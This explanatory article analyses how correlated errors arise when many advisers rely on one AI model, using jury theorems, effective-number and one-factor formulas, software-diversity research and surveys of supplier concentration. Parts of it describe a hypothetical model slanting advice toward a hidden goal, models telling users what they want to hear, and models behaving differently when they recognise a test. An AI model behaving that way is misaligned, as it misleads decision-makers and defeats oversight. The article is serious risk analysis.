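# Correlated misleading advice when many human advisers rely on one AI model

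## What several advisers are for and what a shared model changes

Correlated misleading advice is bad advice that reaches a decision-maker from several advisers at once because they drew on a common source. That source can be a newspaper, a database, an influential colleague or, now, an AI model. Analysts and officials use large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to summarise evidence, test arguments and draft judgements. Governments and companies have long consulted more than one expert on important decisions, expecting one to catch another's mistakes, but this works only to the extent that the experts make their mistakes independently.

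An invented case shows how consulting several advisers can fail. Satellite pictures show a neighbouring state moving armour towards the border, and a minister asks five agencies whether an attack is imminent. The agencies have separate offices and budgets, and mostly separate raw intelligence. At each agency, an analyst who is short of time types a summary of the evidence into an AI assistant and asks what it most likely means. The assistants have different names and are supplied under separate contracts, but they all run on the same model, which gives too much weight to a published calendar of military exercises. By morning the minister has five reports, all of which call the movements an exercise. She takes the agreement as strong evidence and does not call up the reserves, although the reports in effect come from a single source.

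Here, each agency is an adviser and the five together are a panel. On this question, the panel is much closer to one independent source than to five, and the minister cannot tell this from the reports.

### Why a second opinion protects

A second opinion is useful because the second adviser will probably not repeat the first one's mistake. Suppose each of the five agencies, working alone, would get a question like this wrong one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all five will be wrong together once in 100,000 questions (0.1⁵). If they all repeat the answer of one model that is also wrong one time in ten, they will be wrong together once in ten questions. An auditor who checked any one agency's record would still find it right 90 per cent of the time, but the minister would no longer get the dissenting report that would have made her ask for more pictures.

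Both figures are extremes, and a real panel falls somewhere between them. Analysts read the same newspapers and went to the same staff colleges long before they had AI assistants, so their errors were never wholly independent. But few analysts copy an AI's answer without thinking.

Two advisers' errors are independent when learning that one adviser is wrong doesn't change how likely the other is to be wrong. Their opinions can still be correlated, because competent advisers who look at the same border should agree most of the time.

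In engineering, redundancy means having several components do the same job so that it still gets done if one breaks down. This requires the components to fail independently. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, illustrates layered protection with vaccines, masks and hand-washing. None is fully effective, but together they cut infections substantially because they fail for different reasons. Three masks from one faulty batch would protect much less because they would share the same defect.

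*Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from Australia's Gradient Institute, applies the point to groups of AI agents that check one another's work. If every agent has the same flaw, adding agents does not catch it, and the resulting failure looks like successful corroboration. Human advisers can do things that those agents may not be able to, such as telephoning a source or remembering the last time the exercise calendar was wrong. But the same reasoning applies where their judgement rests on the model. A state in which many decision-makers depend on one model or method is usually called a monoculture, by analogy with a field planted with a single variety of crop.

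The agencies may still have had good reason to use the model. Suppose it cut each agency's error rate from one in ten to one in fifty. A minister who reads only one report is better off. But if she reads five, and all of them now follow the model, the chance that all five are wrong rises from one in 100,000, when their errors were independent, to one in fifty. Whether she is better off overall depends on how much she was relying on the agencies to disagree.

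### One model, many assistants

A language model is a very large set of numbers, which a developer has adjusted by training on text, plus a program that uses them to continue the text it receives. The text a user sends is called the prompt. A deployment is a product or service through which people use the model, with its own standing instructions, documents and settings. One model can have thousands of deployments, and the five assistants in the minister's agencies were all deployments of the same model.

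*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains why a small number of similar models will probably power many AI agents. The leading systems are foundation models, which a developer trains on broad data and others then adapt to their own purposes. The training is so expensive that only well-resourced organisations can pay for it. Models that one developer builds from common data, methods or base weights (the numbers that training produced) form a model family. A family might include last year's version, this year's version and a smaller, cheaper one, so an agency that switches between them may change less than it thinks. Different families also overlap, because developers train on much of the same text and sometimes on text that other models generated.

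The randomness in a model's answers works in the minister's favour. A model usually has no single fixed answer to a prompt. In a process called sampling, it gives a probability to each possible next word, the program draws one at random according to those probabilities, and this repeats until the answer is complete. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, a paper on how regulated firms depend on AI, notes that identical inputs may therefore produce different outputs, which makes failures hard to reproduce. Five analysts who typed exactly the same words could also receive different conclusions.

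Separate draws restore less independence the more heavily the model favours one answer. If it strongly favours a wrong answer, the draws will mostly repeat the error. For example, if 95 of every 100 possible draws would end in "exercise", five separate draws all end there 77 per cent of the time. If the model were evenly split, all five would end there about 3 per cent of the time.

### Error, deception and inconsistent misbehaviour

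How worried the minister should be also depends on why the model misled her analysts. In the invented case, it made an ordinary error by giving a calendar the wrong weight, as a tired human might.

In a worse case, the model deceives in pursuit of one lasting goal. Suppose training had left it with an aim, for example to keep the country out of any war, and it slanted its answers to every ministry, month after month, wherever that would serve the aim. Much of the worry about deceptive AI is about systems of this kind. Having five agencies would be no protection against one, because the same model would be shaping all five reports.

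Inconsistent misbehaviour, unlike either of these, is misleading output that appears in some contexts but not others, with no single goal throughout. A model might tell an official what her prompt suggests she wants to hear, but answer the same question honestly when a colleague asks it neutrally. It might even deceive, in the sense of asserting something that its own working contradicts, without its separate deceptions being part of any plan.

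There is decent evidence that model behaviour depends on context in this way, though little of it comes from advisory work. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense got round a model's safety training. That finding concerns refusals rather than bad advice, but it shows that a trivial change of wording can switch a behaviour on or off. A second study they report is closer to the minister's problem. Researchers further trained language models to sound warm and empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false belief or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests hardly moved, so an agency that chose its assistant by test score would not have seen the difference.

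A deeper problem with testing is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and then behave differently than they do on similar tasks in ordinary use. If a developer finds misleading output in one test conversation in a thousand, the rate during a real military crisis could be higher or lower.

This leads to a reassuring argument about inconsistent misbehaviour. A model with no lasting goal misleads only occasionally, so any one adviser will rarely receive misleading output. When one does, the others will have received sound answers, and their reports will expose the bad one. On this argument, a decision-maker with several advisers can tolerate misbehaviour that serves no consistent goal.

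A model that rarely misleads can still mislead several advisers at once. Its misbehaviour may be scattered across a year of unrelated questions, but five advisers who ask about the same border on the same night will send it very similar prompts. If some feature of the situation (a trigger) makes misleading output much more likely, it is present in all five. The other advisers can be relied on to catch a misleading answer only if the model behaves differently from one adviser to the next, and its rare misbehaviour shows only that it behaves differently from one context to the next.

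### How far advisers already share models

The argument matters in practice only if advisers consult the same models. The *International AI Safety Report* series has become more specific on this point with each edition. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), warned that a single model could influence decision-making across many organisations and sectors. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), added that there was little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure, which are components whose failure causes the whole system to fail. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can spread to every application that uses it. They also warn that models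 from separate developers may share weaknesses, because separately built systems seem to process information in similar ways. If so, the risk is greater than one would infer from the number of suppliers.

The best counts of AI model suppliers come from finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct in Britain, published their fourth survey of AI in the sector on 26 October 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the three largest model suppliers accounted for 54 per cent of the supplier relationships that firms reported. The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), put the top three at 44 per cent of reported model providers. The rise is only suggestive because, as Legal 500's *AI In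 Financial Services* (2026) points out, the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions both changed between the surveys. Only 105 of the 196 respondents completed the 2026 survey, and its results describe those firms rather than the whole sector.

A share of relationships is also an awkward measure here, because one firm can have several suppliers. Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, a Cambridge survey published in April, asked instead which suppliers each organisation used. OpenAI supplied 76 per cent of the industry respondents and Google 57 per cent. Five such firms picked at random would all be OpenAI customers about a quarter of the time (0.76 to the fifth power). This is a rough guide at best, because people don't pick advisers at random and two OpenAI customers may be using different models.

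Some large banks are spreading their AI use across several suppliers. Computer Weekly's *Banks reduce reliance on OpenAI as strategies mature* reports, using figures from the benchmarking company Evident, that OpenAI's technology was behind a third of AI use cases at the world's 50 largest banks, down from half of them a year earlier. Anthropic and Google gained share. Three suppliers are better than one for a panel of five advisers, but if each adviser uses one of the three, at least two advisers must still share a supplier.

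The British survey also describes firms working much as the minister's analysts did. Among the firms that answered in full, 80 per cent had deployed AI agents, mostly to recommend actions while humans made the decisions, and only 2 per cent had given agents broad autonomy. So a person typically signs off on what a model suggested, often knowing little about the model. Lewis Silkin reports that 77 per cent of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, and 24 per cent for systems they had bought. *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) records complaints from members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, a forum of firms and regulators, that suppliers change their products with little notice. Shelby observes that even a firm that has fully mapped its own dependencies cannot see those of other firms. Similarly, each agency in the invented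 case could have known everything about its own assistant without knowing that the other four had the same one.

There is less evidence about public bodies. Garvey and colleagues surveyed 130 financial regulators and found that 48 per cent used OpenAI's models, while 24 per cent used no foundation model. Some regulators already use AI for tasks that closely resemble advice, such as scanning for emerging risks and analysing responses to consultations. Overlap with industry also matters, because a regulator is supposed to provide a second opinion on a bank's judgement, and both may well be customers of the same developer.

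Neither survey covers ministries, armed forces or intelligence agencies, where the minister's five reports would come from. Neither measures how often advisers to the same decision-maker put the same question to the same model. Customer shares are a poor substitute, because much of what customers buy has nothing to do with judgement. In the Cambridge survey, the most common uses in industry were internal, led by process automation at 79 per cent, with software engineering and data visualisation at 75 per cent each. Credit risk modelling, which is nearer to advice, was at 54 per cent.

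## How much a panel loses when its errors are correlated

How much protection a panel keeps depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated. The mathematics starts with an eighteenth-century theorem about juries.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about how often majority votes are right. It applies to a group choosing between two answers, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that each member is right with the same probability, p, which is more than one half, and that the members' errors are independent. Among odd-sized groups, which avoid ties, a larger group is then more likely to reach the right answer, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

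Suppose each adviser is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority on a panel of three is wrong if exactly two advisers err (9.6 per cent of cases) or all three do (0.8 per cent), which adds up to 10.4 per cent of cases. The figure falls to 5.8 per cent with five advisers and 2.0 per cent with nine.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who vote in secret and have never met can still fail to be independent, because common causes affect them all. They may have read the same witness statement, learned the same method, or sat in the same hot room. An AI model that every agency consults is another common cause. If one person errs, it is more likely that the common cause was misleading, and therefore that the others erred too.

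One attempt to rescue the theorem holds the common causes fixed, for example by considering only questions on which the shared evidence misleads in a particular way. The advisers' errors on those questions may well be independent. But each adviser is probably wrong more often than right on them, and when that is so, adding advisers makes the majority less accurate. Holding the common causes fixed to secure independence therefore means that the advisers are no longer competent on every kind of question.

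The same encyclopedia entry describes a theorem by the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann that allows for this. Under the theorem, a very large group is right when the circumstances favour the truth, and half the time when they favour neither answer. If the evidence and the shared model together point the wrong way on 15 per cent of questions, a panel of unlimited size is wrong on that 15 per cent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe large crowds as "fallible but better than small groups".

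Their theorem builds on work by Krishna Ladha, who extended Condorcet's result to correlated votes in the early 1990s. Ladha considered interchangeable voters, who are equally accurate and any subset of whom behaves like any other of the same size. Under some further assumptions, he showed that a majority of such voters is still more likely to be right than any one of them. So a panel can still be useful when its members' errors are correlated, but the correlation can leave an error rate that adding members will not remove.

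### The effective number of advisers

The loss is easiest to calculate when advisers estimate a quantity and the decision-maker averages their estimates. Suppose the minister asks her n agencies how many armoured vehicles are near the border. Each estimate is the true number plus an error. Over many such questions, each agency's errors average zero and have variance σ² (the average squared error), and any two agencies' errors have correlation r.

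The error of the average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus a covariance for each ordered pair of members. There are n variances, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance rσ². Dividing the total by n² gives:

variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

If the errors are independent, r is zero and the variance is σ²/n. An average of m independent advisers would therefore have variance σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance of the actual panel and solving for m gives the effective number of advisers:

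effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

The table applies this to ten advisers, each with a typical error of 100 vehicles. "Typical error" means the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.

| Error correlation r | Effective number of advisers, out of ten | Typical error of the average | Most that any panel could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 32 vehicles | no limit |
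| 0.2 | 3.6 | 53 vehicles | 5 advisers |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 80 vehicles | 1.7 advisers |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 95 vehicles | 1.1 advisers |

The last column is 1/r, which the effective number approaches as the panel grows. At a correlation of 0.6, a thousand advisers are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Most of the loss occurs at low correlations. A panel of ten loses more than six effective advisers when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.2, but less than half of one when it rises from 0.6 to 0.9. A panel of analysts with similar training may therefore have lost much of its value before its members began using an AI assistant, and reducing the correlation from 0.9 to 0.6 would recover very little of it.

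Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached the same general conclusion for sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. They described the upper bounds on what dependent sources can provide as remarkably low. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI models classifying pairs of sentences and found that the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent models.

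The derivation assumed that errors average out to zero. If the shared model regularly undercounts vehicles under camouflage, every estimate that relies on it will be too low, and averaging won't remove any of that bias. The effective number measures only how well the panel cancels the part of the error that varies from question to question.

### Yes-or-no judgements

The minister first asked whether an attack was imminent, and answers to that question are counted as votes rather than averaged. The effective number can still serve as a rough guide. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates a majority vote among correlated voters by a vote among the effective number of independent ones, treating the vote count as normally distributed. This is crude for small panels. For a single adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time, the approximation gives an error rate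 of 23 per cent instead of 20.

A one-factor model can be applied directly to votes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) uses one to study groups of AI models that approve or reject proposals. The one-factor model describes human advisers equally well. Banks use it in credit risk to model loans that default together.

1. On each question, every adviser has a hidden score, Z = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε. W is a random influence that all the advisers share, such as how misleading the model's answer is, and ε is a random influence private to the adviser. Both follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and so does Z. The correlation between any two advisers' scores is ρ, the latent correlation.
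2. An adviser is right if the score stays below a cut-off, Φ⁻¹(p). Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time, the cut-off is 0.84.
3. Once W is fixed, only the private influences vary, so the errors are independent. Each adviser is then right with probability Φ([Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × W] / √(1 − ρ)). With p at 0.8 and ρ at 0.6, that is 91 per cent on a typical question (W = 0), 54 per cent on a difficult one (W = 1) and only 13 per cent on a badly misleading one (W = 2).
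4. In an unlimited panel, the share of advisers who are right equals this probability. The majority is therefore wrong whenever the probability falls below one half, which happens when W is greater than Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ.

The chance of such a W is the limiting majority error:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

At p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, an unlimited panel errs when W exceeds 1.09, which happens in about 13.9 per cent of cases. A panel of three independent advisers errs less often, in 10.4 per cent of cases. The next table gives the figures for small panels, averaged over all values of W.

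| Panel size | Majority wrong, independent | Majority wrong, ρ = 0.6 | Everyone wrong, independent | Everyone wrong, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 17.0% | 0.8% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 16.0% | 0.03% | 3.6% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 13.9% | 0% | 0% |

Li and Hai prove that no rule using only the votes can eliminate error, however large the panel, when the latent correlation is above zero for both good and bad proposals.

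More accurate advisers can make up for some of the lost independence. At a latent correlation of 0.6, an unlimited panel whose members are right 89 per cent of the time does about as well as five independent advisers who are right 80 per cent of the time. So if a shared model raised each agency's accuracy from 80 to 89 per cent, the minister might lose nothing overall.

The latent correlation differs from the error correlation used in the effective-number formula. For advisers who are right 80 per cent of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.37. Two such advisers are both wrong on 9.9 per cent of questions, compared with 4 per cent if they were independent. Ten such advisers are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones, but using the latent correlation in the formula would give 1.6.

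### Why unanimity loses most of its protection

An organisation that fears approving something bad can require every adviser to agree. This keeps out bad proposals but also rejects many good ones, while accepting a proposal on a single approval does the reverse. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this trade-off in the 1980s, assuming that advisers' errors were independent. Li and Hai's model shows what happens when errors are correlated.

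If five advisers would each wrongly approve a bad proposal 20 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all five approve it about 3 times in 10,000. At a latent correlation of 0.6, they all approve it 360 times in 10,000, more than a hundred times as often. Requiring unanimity is still better than asking one adviser, but it reduces false approvals by a factor of less than six, compared with 625 when errors are independent.

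Correlated errors weaken a panel because they concentrate false approvals on a few proposals. With independent errors, each additional adviser multiplies the risk that all of them approve a bad proposal by 0.2. With a shared influence, the advisers rarely approve a bad proposal in most cases but nearly always approve it in a few. In a badly misleading case (W = 2), each adviser has an 87 per cent chance of wrongly approving, and all five do so 49 per cent of the time. Cases like this make up much of the risk, and additional advisers hardly reduce it. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) note in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that reliable advisers can fail together in this way without any of them malfunctioning.

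Under a unanimity rule, correlation has the benefit that fewer good proposals fail. If each adviser approves a good proposal 80 per cent of the time, a panel of five independent advisers rejects 67 per cent of good proposals, while a panel of five with a latent correlation of 0.6 rejects 45 per cent. An organisation that cared equally about rejecting good proposals and approving bad ones might welcome this exchange. But most organisations that require unanimity do so because approving a bad proposal would be very harmful, and correlation weakens their protection against that mistake.

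The minister follows the opposite rule and calls up the reserves, or at least asks for more pictures, if even one agency warns of an attack. She misses a real attack only if all five agencies are wrong. If each agency is right 80 per cent of the time, correlated errors raise her risk of missing an attack from 0.03 per cent to 3.6 per cent, the same increase as in the unanimity case.

### When advisers are not interchangeable

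Both the effective-number formula and the limiting majority error assume interchangeable members, but real panels often contain groups whose errors are more correlated with each other than with the rest of the panel's. Suppose three of the minister's five agencies use the same model and always repeat its answer, while the other two are independent. The average error correlation across all ten pairs is only 0.3. But the three agencies are a majority on their own, so a majority vote always gives the model's answer, whatever the other two say, and errs in 20 per cent of cases.

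Correlated errors do less damage to an average. If the three agencies' errors have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and none with the other two agencies', a plain average of the five estimates is as accurate as an average from 2.4 independent advisers. A minister who knew which agencies shared the model could raise that to 3.1 by giving each of those three less weight. If the advisers were interchangeable, she would have no reason to weight them differently.

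Even among identical members, how often the majority errs depends on how their errors become correlated, as well as on the correlation between pairs. The encyclopedia describes a classical model with an opinion leader, whose judgement each of the others copies with some probability. A shared AI model could be that leader. Suppose the AI and each adviser's own judgement are right 80 per cent of the time, and each adviser independently follows the AI on any question with a probability of 61 per cent. The error correlation between two advisers is again about 0.37, but the majority of an unlimited panel matches the AI's answer and is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, compared with 13.9 per cent in the one-factor model.

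In this copying model, the majority of an unlimited panel is always right if each adviser follows the AI less than 37.5 per cent of the time, because when the AI errs, enough advisers judge correctly for themselves to outvote the rest. Above that level, the majority errs exactly as often as the AI. If the advisers instead all follow the AI on the same 37 per cent of questions and all judge for themselves on the rest, the error correlation is the same but the majority errs in only 7.4 per cent of cases.

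A panel can even do worse than one of its members. *Bridging Dependence* (2026), which relates the influence of opinion leaders to standard measures of correlation, warns that correlated errors can reverse the advantage of a majority as well as erode it. Kaniovski (2008) proved that enlarging a positively correlated jury can make it less reliable up to a certain size, after which further members help. For example, three advisers might err only in pairs, with each of the three possible pairs wrong on a different 10 per cent of questions. Each adviser is then right 80 per cent of the time, and the error correlation is 0.375, but the majority is wrong on 30 per cent of questions. Errors are unlikely to follow this pattern in practice, and a shared model tends to make everyone err together. The example nevertheless shows that the one-factor estimates depend on a particular assumption about how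 errors cluster.

### Measured correlations among AI models

Li and Hai, of the Central University of Finance and Economics in Beijing, also measured how strongly AI models' errors are correlated. They gave 28 models four screening tasks with known answers. The first task had 400 items in which the models judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. The second had 400 worked solutions to mathematics problems, half of them with a planted arithmetic mistake. The third had 357 short computer programs, 157 of which the researchers had altered so that they failed a test. The fourth had 400 items that each paired a question with either a true answer or a plausible misconception.

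Twenty of the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and came from ten families. The other eight were commercial services from eight suppliers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each model answered every item four times, once with almost no randomness and three times with some. This produced 174,384 votes to approve or reject.

When the researchers sampled the same model repeatedly, its errors were almost perfectly correlated, with a median latent correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking the majority of three answers from one model reduced the measured loss by an average of only 0.001. This is expected in the one-factor model, because as the latent correlation approaches 1, every voting rule gives the same result as asking once. Five agencies with separate accounts for the same model would therefore have little independence on tasks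 like these, unless their analysts supplied it.

Models from different families did only slightly better. Among the open-weight models, the average latent correlation between families was 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones, with the middle 90 per cent of pairs between about 0.24 and 0.85. For members who are right 80 per cent of the time, the one-factor formula gives a limiting majority error of between 4 and 18 per cent across that range. The choice of models could therefore matter a great deal, but family was a poor guide to which models to combine. On bad items, pairs from the same family had a lower average correlation than pairs from different families (0.48 against 0.60), and the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero after the researchers adjusted for the models' ability and the task.

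Larger committees brought limited gains. Li and Hai measured a committee's loss by combining the share of good items it rejects with the share of bad items it approves. When they enlarged randomly chosen committees from 3 models to 25, the average loss fell from 0.245 to 0.194 on fact-checking and from 0.527 to 0.458 on code review. On mathematics it rose from 0.895 to 0.921, probably because many of the smaller models were close to guessing there.

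### Choosing a voting threshold by measured dependence

An organisation that cannot make its advisers independent can still choose how many approvals to require. The best threshold depends on how common bad proposals are, how serious each kind of mistake is and how the members' errors are correlated. The researchers used half of the items to estimate each model's error rates and the correlations between models, chose thresholds from those estimates, and tested the thresholds on the other half. They repeated this with different weightings, treating a false approval as anywhere from a quarter as important as a false rejection to four times as important.

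Simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.25, where lower is better. Choosing the threshold according to costs, but treating errors as independent, reduced the loss to 52.50. Accounting for the measured correlations reduced it further to 50.77. The total improvement was about 16 per cent, of which roughly four fifths came from weighing the costs and one fifth from measuring the correlations. Accounting for the correlations changed the threshold in 41 per cent of cases, but the average gain from doing so was small, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.68 to 2.33 points that excluded zero.

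In an exploratory breakdown, committees of repeated answers from one model gained only 2 per cent from better approval thresholds, while the other committees gained about 20 per cent. If five votes are nearly always identical, requiring one approval gives almost the same result as requiring five.

Measured correlations between members predicted a committee's performance better than an assumption of independence did. Predictions that used the full set of correlations explained 96.7 per cent of the variation in loss on the test items, compared with 84.0 per cent for predictions that assumed independence. A simplified one-factor version, with one correlation for good items and another for bad ones, explained 90.6 per cent. This supports the one-factor model reasonably well as an approximation, and the gap of 6.1 percentage points between it and the full set shows roughly how much accuracy is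 lost by treating unequal members as interchangeable.

The study has limits that matter for human panels. No people took part, so the near-perfect correlation between repeated answers describes what analysts would receive from a shared model, before they add anything. All four tasks were yes-or-no benchmarks with known answers, which analysts lack when they ask about a neighbour's intentions. The test items also came from the same benchmarks as the items used for estimation. The researchers could not estimate a correlation for models that approved or rejected almost everything, and they had to adjust about three quarters of the estimated correlation matrices to make them mathematically consistent.

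The main experiment also differed from how an analyst would use an assistant, because the models gave one-word verdicts and the commercial models had extended reasoning switched off. When Li and Hai let models reason first, the average latent correlation on bad items fell among eleven open-weight models, most clearly in fact-checking, code review and truthfulness. For five models that repeated the fact-checking task with reasoning, the correlation between a model's own answers fell from 1.00 to about 0.80. They found no clear reduction among the eight commercial models. Even with reasoning, those models' latent correlations were higher than the open-weight average, at 0.84 for fact-checking and 0.76 for truthfulness, though these could be estimated for only a few pairs.

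## How rare misbehaviour can reach every adviser at once

Li and Hai's correlations are averages over hundreds of test items. Such averages can hide the pattern that would hurt the minister most, in which a model answers nearly every question soundly but misleads almost everyone who asks about one of a few subjects. Engineers worked out the mathematics of this pattern in the 1980s while studying a way to make critical software more reliable.

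### Eckhardt and Lee's model

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification. A computer runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority output. The versions form a panel, which works well only if they fail on different inputs. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) asked what happens when some inputs are harder than others.

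Their model centres on a function θ(x), the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. For the minister's agencies, x is a question, and θ(x) is the probability that consulting the shared model once about x produces misleading advice. The calculation for n advisers has two steps.

1. Take a single question x. Each adviser consults the model separately and receives a separate random draw, so the chance that the model misleads all n of them is θ(x)ⁿ.
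2. Average this over the questions that advisers ask, giving common questions more weight than rare ones. The result is E[θⁿ], where E stands for that average.

For two advisers, the definition of variance gives:

chance that the model misleads both = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Someone who knew only the model's average rate and assumed independence would calculate E[θ]². The true figure is E[θ]² plus the variance, Var(θ), which measures how much the risk differs from one question to another. The variance is never negative, so the true figure is never lower than the independent one. Eckhardt and Lee proved that failures are independent only if θ is the same on every question that has a chance of coming up. The one-factor model in the previous section is a special case in which the shared influence W determines θ.

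Eckhardt and Lee assume that the programmers work separately, but stress that this does not make their programs fail independently. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, makes the same point about software security, where AI models increasingly write the code, defend it and probe it for flaws. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for independent checking, defines independence as technical, managerial and financial. Ghanem argues that two organisations could meet all three conditions and still share blind spots because they license the same model.

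### A one per cent error rate, spread out or concentrated

Suppose the model misleads in about 1 per cent of consultations. If the risk is the same for every question, the model misleads all five advisers on about one question in ten billion (0.01⁵).

If instead 1 per cent of questions contain a trigger that raises the risk to 0.9, and the other 99 per cent carry a risk of 0.001, the average risk is still about 1 per cent (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001). But the model now misleads all five advisers on 0.59 per cent of questions (0.01 × 0.9⁵), about 59 million times as often as before. The table adds two intermediate cases. The overall rate is about 1 per cent in every row, and in the last three rows questions without the trigger carry a risk of 0.001.

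| Where the risk lies | Misleads both of two advisers | Misleads at least three of five | Misleads all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every question | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 9% on a tenth of questions | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 45% on 2% of questions | 1 in 250 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 90% on 1% of questions | 1 in 120 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 |

In the last row a majority vote barely helps, because the model misleads a majority of the panel about as often as it misleads any one adviser. The error correlation is 0.81, so the effective number of advisers is about 1.2. A majority vote does nearly as badly in the 45 per cent row, even though all five advisers are rarely wrong together, so a trigger can defeat the vote without working every time.

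An auditor who checked one answer to each of 1,000 randomly chosen questions would expect about ten misleading answers in every row. A larger sample would not distinguish the rows, because this kind of audit never compares two answers to the same question. Asking each question twice would distinguish the first row from the last, because both answers would mislead on about 1 question in 10,000 if the risk were spread evenly and on about 81 in 10,000 if it were concentrated.

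An audit also describes only the mix of questions that people were asking at the time. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. If a crisis raised the share of triggered questions from 1 per cent to 20 per cent, the unchanged model would mislead all five advisers on about 12 per cent of questions.

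The same review explains that a completely predictable fault can look random because nobody knows which inputs will arrive next. A program that fails on a given input will normally fail on it every time until someone repairs the fault. A model that misleads in 1 per cent of consultations could therefore mislead every time it is asked particular questions.

No one could confirm the reassuring figure of one in ten billion by experience, either. At that rate, a minister who asked the five agencies one question a day would wait an average of about 27 million years for a joint failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independent failure when failure rates are so low. They were writing about flight-critical levels of reliability, but anyone who multiplies small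 error rates together faces the same difficulty.

The figures of 0.9 and 0.001 are invented. They show that a minister could have excellent protection or almost none at the same 1 per cent error rate, and she cannot work out which from the rate alone.

### When the advisers use different models

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that teams develop by different methods. For the minister, this corresponds to agencies that consult different AI models, A and B, each with its own risk on every question:

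chance that A and B both mislead = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if questions that are risky for one model tend to be risky for the other. If the two risks are identical, the covariance equals the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. But it can also be zero or, unlike a variance, negative. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* gives the intuition that an input that is difficult under one method may be easy under another. Littlewood concludes in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that deliberately different designs could in theory do better than independent ones.

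If two models both follow the last row of the table and the same questions trigger both, they mislead two advisers together on 0.81 per cent of questions. If half of the triggered questions are common to both, the figure is 0.41 per cent. If they have no triggers in common, it falls to 0.002 per cent. That is about a fifth of the rate for independent failures, because each model misleads less often than it does on average when a question triggers the other.

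Adding a second model can help more than the jury theorem would suggest, or hardly at all, depending on how much its triggers overlap with the first model's. Li and Hai's results imply that the errors of real models usually overlap, and that knowing who supplies the models is a poor guide to the amount of overlap.

Ghanem uses the same formula for a model that checks another's work. If an analyst drafts a report with one assistant and asks a second to look for mistakes, a mistake survives when the drafter makes it and the checker misses it. The covariance between those two probabilities shows how much weaker the check is than it appears. Ghanem proposes measuring this by comparing how often the checker misses the drafter's mistakes with how often it misses mistakes that someone planted independently. A ratio above 1 means that the two models share blind spots. Ghanem calls it a hypothesis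 that builder, defender and tester all fail together when they share a model, because nobody has yet measured all three at once.

### The 1986 experiment and its replication with AI agents

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without communicating. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million randomly generated cases. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometric calculations.

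Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the study. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed their experiment. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) have since repeated it with AI in place of the students, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*.

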